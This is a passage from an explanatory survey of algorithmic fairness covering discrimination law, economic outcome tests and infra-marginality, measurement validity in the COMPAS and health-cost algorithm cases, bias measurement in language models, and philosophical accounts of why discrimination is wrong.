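US courts meet the same difficulty when they decide whether an employer acted "because of" sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which involved a man fired for being gay, the Supreme Court applied a but-for test. This test changes "one thing at a time" and checks whether the employer would still have acted as it did. The majority compared the man with a woman who was also attracted to men. The employer would not have fired her, so the majority concluded that it had discriminated by sex. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman who was also attracted to her own sex. The employer would have fired her too, so they concluded that it had not discriminated by sex.

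Both sides changed one thing but disagreed about what to hold fixed, and the test cannot resolve that disagreement. Mossé and colleagues suggest that a defender of the majority's result could treat norms about whom men and women should love as part of what gender is. On that view, an employer who punishes a man for breaking those norms discriminates by gender.

Computer scientists looking for a legal definition of discrimination may find a misleading one in Pearl's textbook. It quotes an appeals court, which said the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee's race had been different "and everything else had been the same". Phenomenal World notes that legal scholars do not consider this decision especially important. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, repeats Kohler-Hausmann's criticism that the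 quotation treats race as skin colour. Title VII also contains a different standard for disparate treatment, under which a claimant can establish an unlawful practice by showing that sex or race was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the employer.

### What designers get wrong

The simplest mistake is to test a model by changing only the entry for race or sex. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, describes counterfactual fairness this way, with "all other attributes" held constant. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what the protected attribute does not influence. A model that predicts admission from the department alone has no entry for sex, so it passes the simple test automatically. Passing that test therefore requires little more than deleting the protected attribute. In the invented university, the same model fails Kusner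 and colleagues' test, because many of the women would have chosen maths if they had been men.

A designer can also make the moral choice by leaving the software's default settings in place. Some methods toggle race or sex and keep only the effects along paths the designer considers fair (*Disparate Causes*, part two, Phenomenal World, 2019). The university has no gap to correct if the choice of department is a fair path, and a gap of 12 points if it isn't. Admissions data cannot show which is right, so a designer who reports only one figure has taken a position on whether women should bear the consequences of having been discouraged from maths.

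The law school example carries a different risk. Kusner and colleagues assumed that its "knowledge" variable is independent of race and sex. If worse schools have left some students knowing less, the variable measures something like what they would have known with better schooling. That may be a good basis for admitting them, but a university that mistakes it for what they know now may fail to offer the extra teaching they need.

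Finally, a designer may treat a small or missing direct effect as proof that an organisation does not discriminate. A résumé study cannot detect discrimination that begins at the interview, and it can miss differences that are small in each decision but add up over a career. Kohler-Hausmann argues that the method also suits some organisations badly. Nobody in the chain of command of New York's police department sees two neighbourhoods that are identical apart from race. The department has about 36,000 officers, and a racial gap in stops may result from where commanders send them and how their superiors measure performance.

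*Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, a law article, suggests that designers ask why sex predicts the trait of interest, which is a more useful causal question than what would happen if sex alone changed. If past injustice is the likely reason, courts should presume that the government may not use sex as a predictor. In the example of the invented university, designers would need to find out why women with the same liking for maths as men apply to history. The evidence would have to come from schools, because the admissions records show only which subject each applicant chose.

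## Economics and measurement theory on what a gap between groups shows

A fairness metric measures the size of a gap between groups, but it does not show what caused the gap or whether anyone acted wrongly. Since the 1950s economists have tried to separate prejudice from other causes of such gaps, using much the same records of decisions and outcomes that fairness researchers use now. Before interpreting a gap, specialists in measurement check whether the recorded outcome represents what people take it to represent.

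### Prejudice, averages and beliefs that come true

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker described discrimination as a taste that people pay to indulge. An employer with this taste turns away an excellent minority applicant, hires someone less productive and earns less. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, quotes Becker as also including an employer who is not hostile to minority workers but merely "ignorant of their true efficiency", though some later economists reserved the term for intentional discrimination.

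Edmund Phelps in 1972 and Kenneth Arrow in 1973 explained why an employer who cares only about profit might treat groups differently. In their explanation, known as statistical discrimination, the employer judges individuals partly by their group's average because information about each person is costly or poor. Car insurers do this when they charge men more because men have more accidents on average.

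In Phelps's model the employer sees a test score and combines it with the group's average:

predicted ability = r × test score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is the test's reliability, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect test. Suppose r is 0.6 and the averages are 60 in group a and 50 in group b. If two applicants both score 70, the employer predicts 66 for the one from group a and 62 for the one from group b.

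A gap can appear even if the groups have the same average. Suppose both average 60, but the test's reliability is 0.6 for group a and only 0.3 for group b. An applicant who scores 70 then gets a prediction of 66 in group a and 63 in group b, while one who scores 50 gets 54 and 57. Applicants who score above the average get lower predictions if they belong to the group that the test measures less reliably, and those who score below it get higher ones.

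US law often forbids statistical discrimination even when the averages are correct, as it did for the pension plan that charged women more. Police may use race to decide whom to search only in narrow circumstances, such as when they have a reliable description of a suspect.

Arrow also saw that an employer's beliefs can produce the differences they describe. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed this idea in a 1993 model, which a small invented case can illustrate. Workers in two identical groups can pay for training. The cost varies evenly between workers, from nothing to $10,000, and a good job is worth $10,000 more than the alternative. Employers cannot observe training, but they can give a test:

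| Test result | Trained workers | Untrained workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 40% | 0% |
| Unclear | 60% | 20% |
| Fail | 0% | 80% |

Employers will hire anyone who has at least a 75% chance of being trained. They believe 80% of group a is trained, so when an applicant from that group has an unclear result, they put the chance at 92% and hire the applicant. Trained workers in group a therefore always get the job, and untrained ones get it 20% of the time. Training is worth $8,000 to a worker in group a, so the 80% whose training costs less than that pay for it.

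Employers believe that only 40% of group b is trained. A group b applicant with an unclear result then has a 67% chance of being trained, and employers reject them. Training raises a group b worker's chance of getting the job only from 0 to 40%, so it is worth $4,000, and 40% of the group pays for it. Employers' beliefs about both groups turn out to be correct.

An auditor would find that the employers' estimates are calibrated within groups and that the employers require the same 75% chance from everybody. The auditor would also find base rates of 80% and 40%, but the data would not show that the employers' own beliefs sustain this gap. Coate and Loury found that a hiring quota might break the cycle or make it worse. If employers meet the quota by lowering the standard for group b, its workers may have even less reason to train.

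### The outcome test

The simplest check for discrimination compares how often each group gets the favourable decision. Researchers call this a benchmark test, and usually adjust it for relevant differences, such as loan applicants' incomes and credit scores. If they lack data on something the lender properly considered, they may mistake a sound decision for a biased one. Adjusting for too much can hide discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, which a researcher will miss after adjusting for the borrower's neighbourhood.

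Becker proposed looking at the results of decisions instead. If a lender demands more of minority applicants, those who get loans will be unusually safe and will repay more often than white borrowers. This comparison, now called the outcome test, needs no data on applicants the lender refused. For police searches, researchers compare hit rates, the shares of searches that find contraband. A lower hit rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker grounds. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) calls the outcome test one of the most popular ways to detect discrimination.

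Computer scientists who check predictive parity calculate the same figures. But Becker's followers use them to infer the standard that the decision-maker applied, and that inference can be wrong.

Suppose police stop 1,000 drivers from each of two groups and search everyone who has at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers with a 5% chance | 500 | 500 |
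| Drivers with a higher chance | 500, at 50% | 500, at 15% |
| Searched | 500 | 500 |
| Found with contraband | 250 | 75 |
| Hit rate | 50% | 15% |

The police apply one threshold to everyone, but a researcher who uses the outcome test will conclude that the police are biased against group B, because searches of its members succeed far less often.

Becker's reasoning applies to marginal cases, people who only just qualify for a search. If police used the same threshold for both groups, drivers at the threshold would carry contraband equally often in each. But a hit rate is an average over everyone searched, including people far above the threshold, and group A has many of those. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

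The test can also identify the wrong group as the victim. Suppose the police discriminate against group A by searching any member whose chance of carrying contraband is above 4%. They now search all 1,000 members and find contraband on 275, a hit rate of 27.5%. Group B's hit rate is still 15%, so the researcher again reports bias against group B.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show that combining a comparison of search rates with a comparison of hit rates does not always help. They describe two hypothetical towns in which police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Both tests therefore indicate bias against red drivers in both towns. This is correct in the first town, where police search red drivers who have at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband, but blue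 drivers only if the chance is at least 35%. It is wrong in the second, where the threshold for blue drivers is only 25%. The two towns have the same search and hit rates because blue drivers' chances of carrying contraband are more spread out in the second town, so officers there can more easily tell the guilty from the innocent.

#### The same problem with error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel extended this argument to the error rates in fairness criteria. In the police example, 725 drivers in group A and 900 in group B carry nothing. The police search 250 and 425 of them, so the false positive rates are 34% and 47%. The true positive rates also differ, at 91% and 75%. The police fail equalized odds even though they apply the same standard to everyone.

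If police raised the threshold to 20% for everybody, they would search nobody in group B. The false positive rate would be 34% for group A and 0% for group B, so the gap would now disadvantage group A. The direction of the gap depends on where the threshold falls among each group's risks, even when police treat equally risky people alike.

Police could equalize the original false positive rates by also searching about 97 of group A's low-risk drivers. About 92 of them would be carrying nothing, and no one in group B would be better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to equal error rates because, to achieve them, designers often have to treat low-risk members of one group as high-risk, or high-risk members of another as low-risk, which may harm people in every group.

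The legal scholar Ian Ayres discussed infra-marginality in detail in 2002, fourteen years before the COMPAS dispute, and some researchers were already aware of it in 1993. This earlier work seems to have been only partly neglected. ProPublica and many later researchers treated unequal error rates as a sign of bias, but Simoiu and colleagues published their analysis within months of ProPublica's story, and industry researchers took up the idea too. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of LinkedIn, uses Becker's concept of taste and the economists' term "infra-marginality" to explain why employers can hold two groups to the same standard and still see different average results.

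### Traffic stops in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues tested whether infra-marginality matters in practice. They obtained records of 9.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014 and analysed the 4.5 million made by the 100 largest local police departments.

They used a model to estimate the thresholds directly. In the model, each stopped driver has some chance of carrying contraband, these chances follow a smooth curve for each race and department, and officers search everyone whose chance is above a threshold. They then looked for the curves and thresholds that best reproduce the recorded search and hit rates.

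For each race in each department, the model has three unknowns (the curve's average, its spread and the threshold), but the data contain only two numbers, a search rate and a hit rate. The researchers solved this by assuming that each curve combines an effect of race, the same in every department, with an effect of the department, the same for every race. With four groups and 100 departments, the model then has 606 unknowns and 800 observations.

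| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

For the state as a whole, the tests largely agree about Black and Hispanic drivers. For Asian drivers, the outcome test suggests discrimination, but their estimated threshold is close to that for white drivers. Results for individual departments conflict more often. In 42 of the 100 departments, the benchmark and outcome tests disagree about whether officers discriminate against Black or white drivers.

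Raleigh is the main example. Its officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The outcome test would indicate discrimination against white drivers, because searches of them succeeded less often. The model instead estimates a search threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests discrimination against Black drivers. One possible reason for the disagreement is that officers reported seeing suspected contraband three times as often when they stopped Black drivers. Searches that follow such sightings usually succeed, so they raise the average hit rate for Black drivers and may hide weaker grounds for the other searches.

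The estimates depend on the assumed curves, and nobody can observe an officer's threshold to check them. The model would also be wrong if officers searched more readily at night and stopped more Black drivers then. However, the results changed little when the researchers simulated officers whose thresholds varied from stop to stop. Simoiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know for sure which test gives the right answer for Raleigh. They make a stronger case that the outcome test can mislead than that any particular department discriminates.

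### When a single threshold is still unjust

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and treating equally risky people alike. This can require using a protected attribute such as sex. Women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

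The recommendation goes beyond calibration. Suppose a bank lends only to people with at least an 86% chance of repaying. In one neighbourhood, half the applicants have a 95% chance and the other half have a 45% chance. If the bank looks only at the address, it gives everyone there a score of 70% and refuses them all. The score is calibrated, because 70% of these people would repay, but the bank has turned away every applicant who met its 86% threshold. A bank could do this deliberately to exclude a minority, or a careless designer could do it by leaving out income.

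One objection to this approach is that it takes people's risks as given. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a 2020 article in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus consider disabled borrowers. If employers discriminate against disabled people, some of them will earn less and find it harder to repay a loan. A lender can estimate their risk accurately, apply one threshold to everyone and still disadvantage them because of the employers' discrimination. Equal opportunity does not help, because it protects only borrowers who would repay.

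The same objection applies to the police example. Group B's riskier drivers have only a 15% chance of carrying contraband because officers cannot tell the few who do from the many who do not. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that innocent people who expect unfair treatment may become nervous and evasive, which makes them look like people with something to hide. If so, earlier discrimination helps explain why police now search 47% of group B's innocent drivers, and those drivers could have a fair complaint even though the officers apply a single standard.

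Corbett-Davies and Goel accept part of this. They write that single thresholds do not work in all circumstances, and that a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by setting different standards for different groups. They deny that the popular criteria are a good way to achieve such aims, and the 97 extra searches support them. But an objection to a remedy does not show that the drivers have no grounds for complaint. Estimates of thresholds can help a court decide whether officers have a double standard, but not who should bear the burden of a risk that past injustice created.

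### Constructs and their measurement

The examples so far have assumed that the outcome is recorded correctly. A search usually shows whether a driver is carrying contraband, but many systems predict something harder to observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings together methods that psychologists, education researchers and political scientists use for such cases.

In measurement theory, the thing a researcher wants to measure is called a construct. Socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending are constructs. Nobody can observe them directly, so researchers infer them from things they can observe, such as income, pupils' test scores or arrests. Each inference relies on assumptions. Even measuring height requires some, for example about whether shoes count. Errors may also differ between groups. On dating websites, both men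 and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more.

Researchers test the assumptions by checking reliability and validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when the construct has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, which suggests that the scores were unreliable.

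The British benefits system Universal Credit had a similar fault. It totalled a claimant's wages over a month that began on the day they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits. Officials could have found the problem by checking whether a claimant's measured income depended on the starting date.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven kinds.

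| Kind of validity | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the results look plausible | A jump from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content | Whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else | Income leaves out an artist's inherited wealth |
| Convergent | Whether it agrees with trusted measures of the same construct | One teacher had a low score but excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and parents |
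| Discriminant | Whether it also captures something it should not | A measure of social status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Whether it predicts related facts that were not used to calculate it | Height should help to predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Whether it supports what researchers believe about the construct | People of lower status tend to have worse health |
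| Consequential | What happens when people use it | Teachers rated by test scores may teach to the test |

Computer scientists usually test a model by checking how well it predicts the recorded outcome for new people. This test differs from all seven checks, and a model that predicts arrests very accurately can still measure crime badly.

Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with scores from other tools that count arrests, but all these tools would share the same fault. Jacobs and Wallach therefore require comparison with a measure that researchers have already validated.

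One limit of the framework is that its kinds of validity overlap. Jacobs and Wallach say that the line between predictive and hypothesis validity is not always clear. Validity is also a matter of degree, so the checks do not give a pass or fail result. The psychologist Samuel Messick included a measure's consequences in its validity, which makes it harder to say that a measure is accurate but that people misuse it. Flaugher's 1973 distinction between a biased test and an unfair use of a test avoided this difficulty.

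Jacobs and Wallach apply the same ideas to fairness, which they call a contested construct because people understand it in conflicting ways. They conclude, as the psychometricians did in 1976, that disputes over how to define fairness, such as the one between ProPublica and Northpointe, are about values, so better measurement will not settle them.

They also provide evidence of neglect, writing that measurement modelling is largely missing from computer science and that they expect some social scientists "may even wonder why we chose to write this paper". They do not count papers to support the claim, but their examples show what can go wrong when measurement modelling is left out.

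### Illness measured by cost

The best-documented example is a commercial health-care algorithm whose designers used medical spending to represent patients' needs. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it was trained to predict and the patients' later medical records.

Hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. The industry estimated that such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm did not use race. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above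 the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

An auditor who tested the algorithm against cost, the outcome it predicted, would have concluded that it was not racially biased, because its score was close to calibrated within groups. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and in the top 5% of scores they were $35,541 and $34,059.

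The audit would have missed the problem because the hospital and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost was therefore bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were.

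To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is probably more than any algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm had to predict.

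They also trained three algorithms that differed only in the outcome they predicted.

| Predicted outcome | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

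Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new algorithm was worse at finding high-cost patients but better at finding the sick patients the programme was meant to help.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers changed the predicted outcome to a combination of health and cost, without adding a fairness constraint or using race as an input. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

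The new outcome, a count of chronic conditions, may still understate illness among people who see doctors less, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Both versions assume that the sickest patients will benefit most from the programme, an assumption that the researchers say raises a separate and difficult causal question. Even so, the study shows that choosing a better outcome can reduce a disparity that a standard fairness metric would not have revealed.

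The study is stronger evidence of harm than the earlier cases because it connects one design choice to patients who missed out on care. Health researchers had known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients for the same needs, so the designers could have anticipated the problem. But the designers were not fairness researchers. Predicting cost was standard practice in the industry, and an actuarial society had judged ten such algorithms by how well they predicted it. The case counts against fairness research mainly because someone who applied its criteria to the recorded outcome would have approved the algorithm.

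### Crime measured by arrest

The COMPAS data have a similar fault that is much harder to repair. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), by a team that included computer scientists and criminal justice specialists, examines ProPublica's data and similar datasets. These data record arrests rather than crimes, and police can arrest innocent people and miss guilty ones.

If arrest rates for the same conduct differ by race, a metric based on arrests can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool labels 100 people high-risk and 100 low-risk in each of two groups. Police arrest 80% of reoffenders in the first group but 50% in the second, and never arrest an innocent person.

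| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk: arrested again | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| High-risk: reoffended | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Low-risk: arrested again | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Low-risk: reoffended | 25 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| False positive rate, using arrests | 43% | 43% |
| False positive rate, using offences | 40% | 25% |

An auditor who measures reoffending by arrests will find that the tool satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. But people labelled high-risk have a 50% chance of reoffending in one group and an 80% chance in the other. Among people who do not reoffend, those in the heavily policed group are also more likely to be labelled high-risk.

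Northpointe defended its risk score and ProPublica criticised it, but both used re-arrest to measure reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same offence, a score calibrated for arrests exaggerates the danger that Black defendants pose, so Northpointe's defence does not hold for crime itself. ProPublica's figures also miscount how many defendants were wrongly labelled, because they treat people who reoffended without being caught as if they had not reoffended.

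Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where they expect less bias than for minor drug offences. In reply, Bao and colleagues cite a study that found racial differences in arrest rates even for violent offences. They also mention surveys in which people report their own offences, which can add information missing from arrest records. But nobody has a complete record of crime to correct the arrest data with, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues could compare costs with laboratory results.

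Pretrial tools also predict failure to appear in court. Selbst and colleagues suggested that this outcome may partly measure poverty. Bao and colleagues object to its common name, "flight risk", because the records do not separate people who fled from those who could not get to court.

Bao and colleagues found problems with the other columns too. The COMPAS data treat Hispanic as a race rather than an ethnicity and have no category for Native Hawaiians. In another set of records, officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except people they had described as Black. Past arrests, a standard input, may mean different things for different people. They quote a former public defender in New Orleans who thought that three arrests showed little about a Black man, since police arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things", but that the same record suggested a white man was really bad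 news.

Some faults come from the way ProPublica assembled the file. It followed defendants for two years, which is often longer than a case lasts, so some of the arrests came after the pretrial period the tool was supposed to cover. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica also mistakenly kept people it could observe for less than two years if they had a new offence, while leaving out those who had none. Suppose it could observe only half of 200 defendants for two years, and 30% of each half reoffended. The file would then contain all 100 from the first half and only the 30 reoffenders from the second, so the recidivism rate would appear to be 60 of 130, or 46%.

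This mistake affects the two sides' figures differently. Extra reoffenders raise the base rate and the apparent accuracy of a high-risk label. They need not change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's main finding may therefore be less affected than the figures fairness researchers calculated from its file. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* says that researchers had used the file as it was, apparently without examining it closely, although it was perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field.

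*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey, repeats Bao and colleagues' advice not to use the COMPAS data to demonstrate new methods. The advice is hard to follow because researchers need to compare their results with earlier ones. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists the objections and accepts them, but still uses the data for "a technical comparison" with a previous method. That is defensible if readers draw no conclusions about courts. A researcher who wants to draw such conclusions could at least calculate how the results would change under different assumptions about biased arrests, an approach Bao and colleagues describe.

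### Measuring language models

Researchers have begun to apply measurement theory to language models, where the same problem arises. To test a model for bias, a researcher might give it pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention and record which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The researcher then has to show that the resulting score measures bias.

*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) used ideas from psychometrics to assess bias tests. Other researchers had already catalogued many faulty items in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two popular sets of sentence pairs. Jacobs and Wallach's framework had also been applied to measures of bias in word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. But the paper found few complete frameworks for checking whether bias measures are valid and reliable.

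*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models that grade the output of other models. Developers use these automatic judges because human graders are slow and expensive. A reliable judge should give the same answer the same grade on different days. A researcher would check convergent validity by comparing the judge's grades with those of people. As with COMPAS and other tools based on arrests, agreement is reassuring only if the human grades are sound. If the human graders mark down a dialect, a judge that copies them will agree with them closely and repeat the bias.

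## Moral and political philosophy on what makes discrimination wrong

An auditor can show that a hospital's algorithm underestimates how ill Black patients are, and may even find the cause. No fairness criterion determines whether this wrongs the patients, or why. Moral philosophers try to explain what makes discrimination wrong when it is wrong. Political philosophers ask which inequalities are unjust, whether or not anybody has discriminated.

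Most moral philosophy on discrimination is recent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* quotes Sophia Moreau's remark in 2010 that "few philosophers have written on the topic", and Benjamin Eidelson still called the shortage an embarrassment in 2015. By then fair machine learning had a yearly workshop. There were therefore few philosophical theories of discrimination that computer scientists could have neglected, but the main theories of equality were already available, since they date from between 1971 and 1999.

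### What counts as discrimination

The encyclopedia starts from a generic definition that an act discriminates against people if it disadvantages them because of some trait they have. A manager who dislikes women and fires one for that reason clearly discriminates. Philosophers disagree about harder cases because they interpret "because of" differently. If it refers to motives, the definition excludes an employer who requires a high school diploma without thinking about race, and probably excludes every algorithm. If it refers to causes, both can count as discriminating, but the definition becomes too broad. Suppose a landlord turns away a tenant for her religion, which she learned from her parents. Her parents' teaching is also a cause of the refusal, but nobody would say that the landlord refused her because of that teaching.

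Philosophers also disagree about which traits can be grounds for discrimination. Some accept any trait, even having been born in a hospital painted pink. Others accept only membership of a socially important group, such as a race or a religion. A machine learning model may well disadvantage people for combinations of traits that have no social meaning, and only the first view could count this as discrimination.

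### Four accounts of the wrong

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) contains the best-known harm-based account. On this view, discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off, and harm to people who are already badly off counts for more. The account fits the case of the hospital's algorithm, because sick patients missed extra care and the designers' intentions do not matter. Harmless discrimination is harder to explain. If the woman whom the manager fired soon finds a better-paid job, Lippert-Rasmussen can say that losing the first job was a local disadvantage, although she is better off overall. This explains why the firing still counts as discrimination, but it explains less well why the firing was seriously wrong, as most people would think even if no other woman ever heard about it.

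Eidelson (2015) argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself, because it disrespects the personhood of the people it disfavours. On this view, the manager's act is wrong whatever happens to the woman afterwards. The hospital's algorithm is harder to judge, because its designers followed standard practice in predicting cost and did not use race.

Reuben Binns's overview, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, considers how accounts based on mental states might still apply to algorithms. Developers may deliberately build in a bias, negligently ignore a disparity, or train a model on the decisions of prejudiced people. A team that trains a model on medical bills, unaware of the problem, does none of these things. Eidelson accepts a similar result for disparate impact. He regards laws against it as programmes for spreading opportunity more widely, which may be good policy even where nobody has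 committed the wrong he describes.

Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) argues that whether discrimination is wrong depends on what it expresses. It is wrong if it demeans people by treating them as unworthy of equal concern. A teacher who seats pupils by surname demeans nobody, but one who seats them by race probably demeans some of them, even if the seats are equally good and the teacher means well. What an act expresses depends on the society in which it takes place. The account works well for public acts such as airport searches. It is harder to apply to a score that a model computes from hundreds of variables and that applicants never see, because it is unclear what such a score expresses.

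Hellman has since developed the idea of compounding injustice, which *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) summarises as the view that relying on evidence of an earlier injustice is troubling because it adds to the original wrong. This idea fits the hospital case better, because past discrimination may have contributed to the lower spending on Black patients. But if a child has lead poisoning because the city neglected the neighbourhood, a doctor who treats the child also relies on evidence of an injustice, and the treatment reduces the damage. The objection therefore has to depend on whether someone uses the evidence to burden the victims again.

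Moreau's *Faces of Inequality* (2020) gives several reasons why discrimination is wrong instead of one. Discrimination may subordinate a group. It may deprive people of what Moreau calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to make decisions without having to treat their race or sex as a disadvantage. Or it may deny them a basic good they need to participate in society as equals. The hospital's algorithm is wrong for at least the last reason.

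Critics ask why Moreau's list has three items when Hellman's demeaning treatment seems to be a plausible fourth. Car insurance that costs young men more is a harder case for Moreau's theory. Charging young men more does not subordinate them, and driving may not be a basic good, but a young man does have to consider his sex when he decides whether to buy a car. Someone must still judge whether he has a right to make that decision without considering his sex.

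Lippert-Rasmussen, the leading defender of the harm account, calls the prospects of any single explanation of what makes discrimination wrong "bleak" in *Wrongful Discrimination* (2025). Harm, disrespect and unequal social relations can each explain some standard cases, but Lippert-Rasmussen thinks all three do less well with indirect discrimination, implicit bias and algorithms.

### The complaint about generalising

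People also often object to using algorithms because it means judging individuals by the behaviour of others. Binns gives the example of an employer who reads that smokers are less productive on average and so rejects a hard-working smoker. If this is wrong because the employer fails to treat the applicant as an individual, then nearly all machine learning is wrong too, because a model gives the same output for any two people with the same recorded features.

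The philosopher Frederick Schauer replies that supposedly individual judgments are generalisations too. If the employer gives applicants a productivity test instead, it still has to generalise from test scores to performance at work, and some people who do badly on the test would have been good employees. On Schauer's view, the smoker's real complaint is that the employer used a crude generalisation when a better one was available. Whether the employer should have paid for the test depends on its cost and on how many people the employer misjudges without it. This view supports the use of accurate models, but it does not explain why generalising by race seems worse than generalising by smoking.

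### Matching theories of equality to criteria

Binns concludes that "fairness" in machine learning is best understood as a placeholder for various ideas about equality. Some of these ideas resemble particular fairness criteria, but the resemblance can be misleading.

John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) includes a principle of fair equality of opportunity, under which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The equal opportunity criterion in machine learning has a similar name, but it compares people who are equally qualified now, after schools and families have had their effect.

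The earlier example of a training course shows the difference. There, 60 of 100 applicants in group a are qualified, and 30 of 100 in group b. The test selects 80% of the qualified people in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But suppose the two groups were born with the same talent and ambition, and poor schools explain the gap in qualifications. When the unqualified people who pass are included, a member of group a has a 56% chance of a place and a member of group b has a 38% chance, so the arrangement violates Rawls's principle. Demographic parity would equalise those chances, but it might admit people to a course that they cannot complete. Rawls's principle applies to a society's main institutions, including its schools, and a single test is the wrong place to enforce it.

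Luck egalitarians accept inequality that results from people's free choices but not inequality that results from bad luck. Binns applies this view to the choice of input features. COMPAS did not use race, but it did use facts about a defendant's family, friends and neighbourhood. A luck egalitarian would object to any of these that the defendant did not choose, whether or not they correlate with race, but none of the criteria in this debate tests whether the defendant chose them.

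The match fails partly because data rarely show whether someone had a choice. It also fails because choices can deserve protection, as Elizabeth Anderson pointed out in 1999. Someone who gives up paid work to look after a relative has chosen to earn less, and a strict luck egalitarian would not compensate them. Binns applies the point to COMPAS, where someone who stays in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it should perhaps not receive a higher risk score for doing so.

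Anderson's own view, relational equality, is that people should be able to live together as equals, without some dominating or looking down on others. Equal shares matter only so far as they serve this aim. No standard fairness criterion comes close to capturing this view. A benefits office that treats every claimant as a probable cheat and makes them all prove their innocence could have equal error rates across every group, and Anderson would still have a serious objection to it.

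Binns also suggests matching fairness criteria to areas of life, following Michael Walzer's idea that different "spheres" have different rules of justice. Equality of opportunity may suit hiring, where we accept that the most qualified person gets the job. It does not suit voting, since a test that everyone may take would still exclude people who have a right to vote. For airport security, Binns suggests that searching groups at equal rates may matter to social solidarity even if the groups pose different risks.

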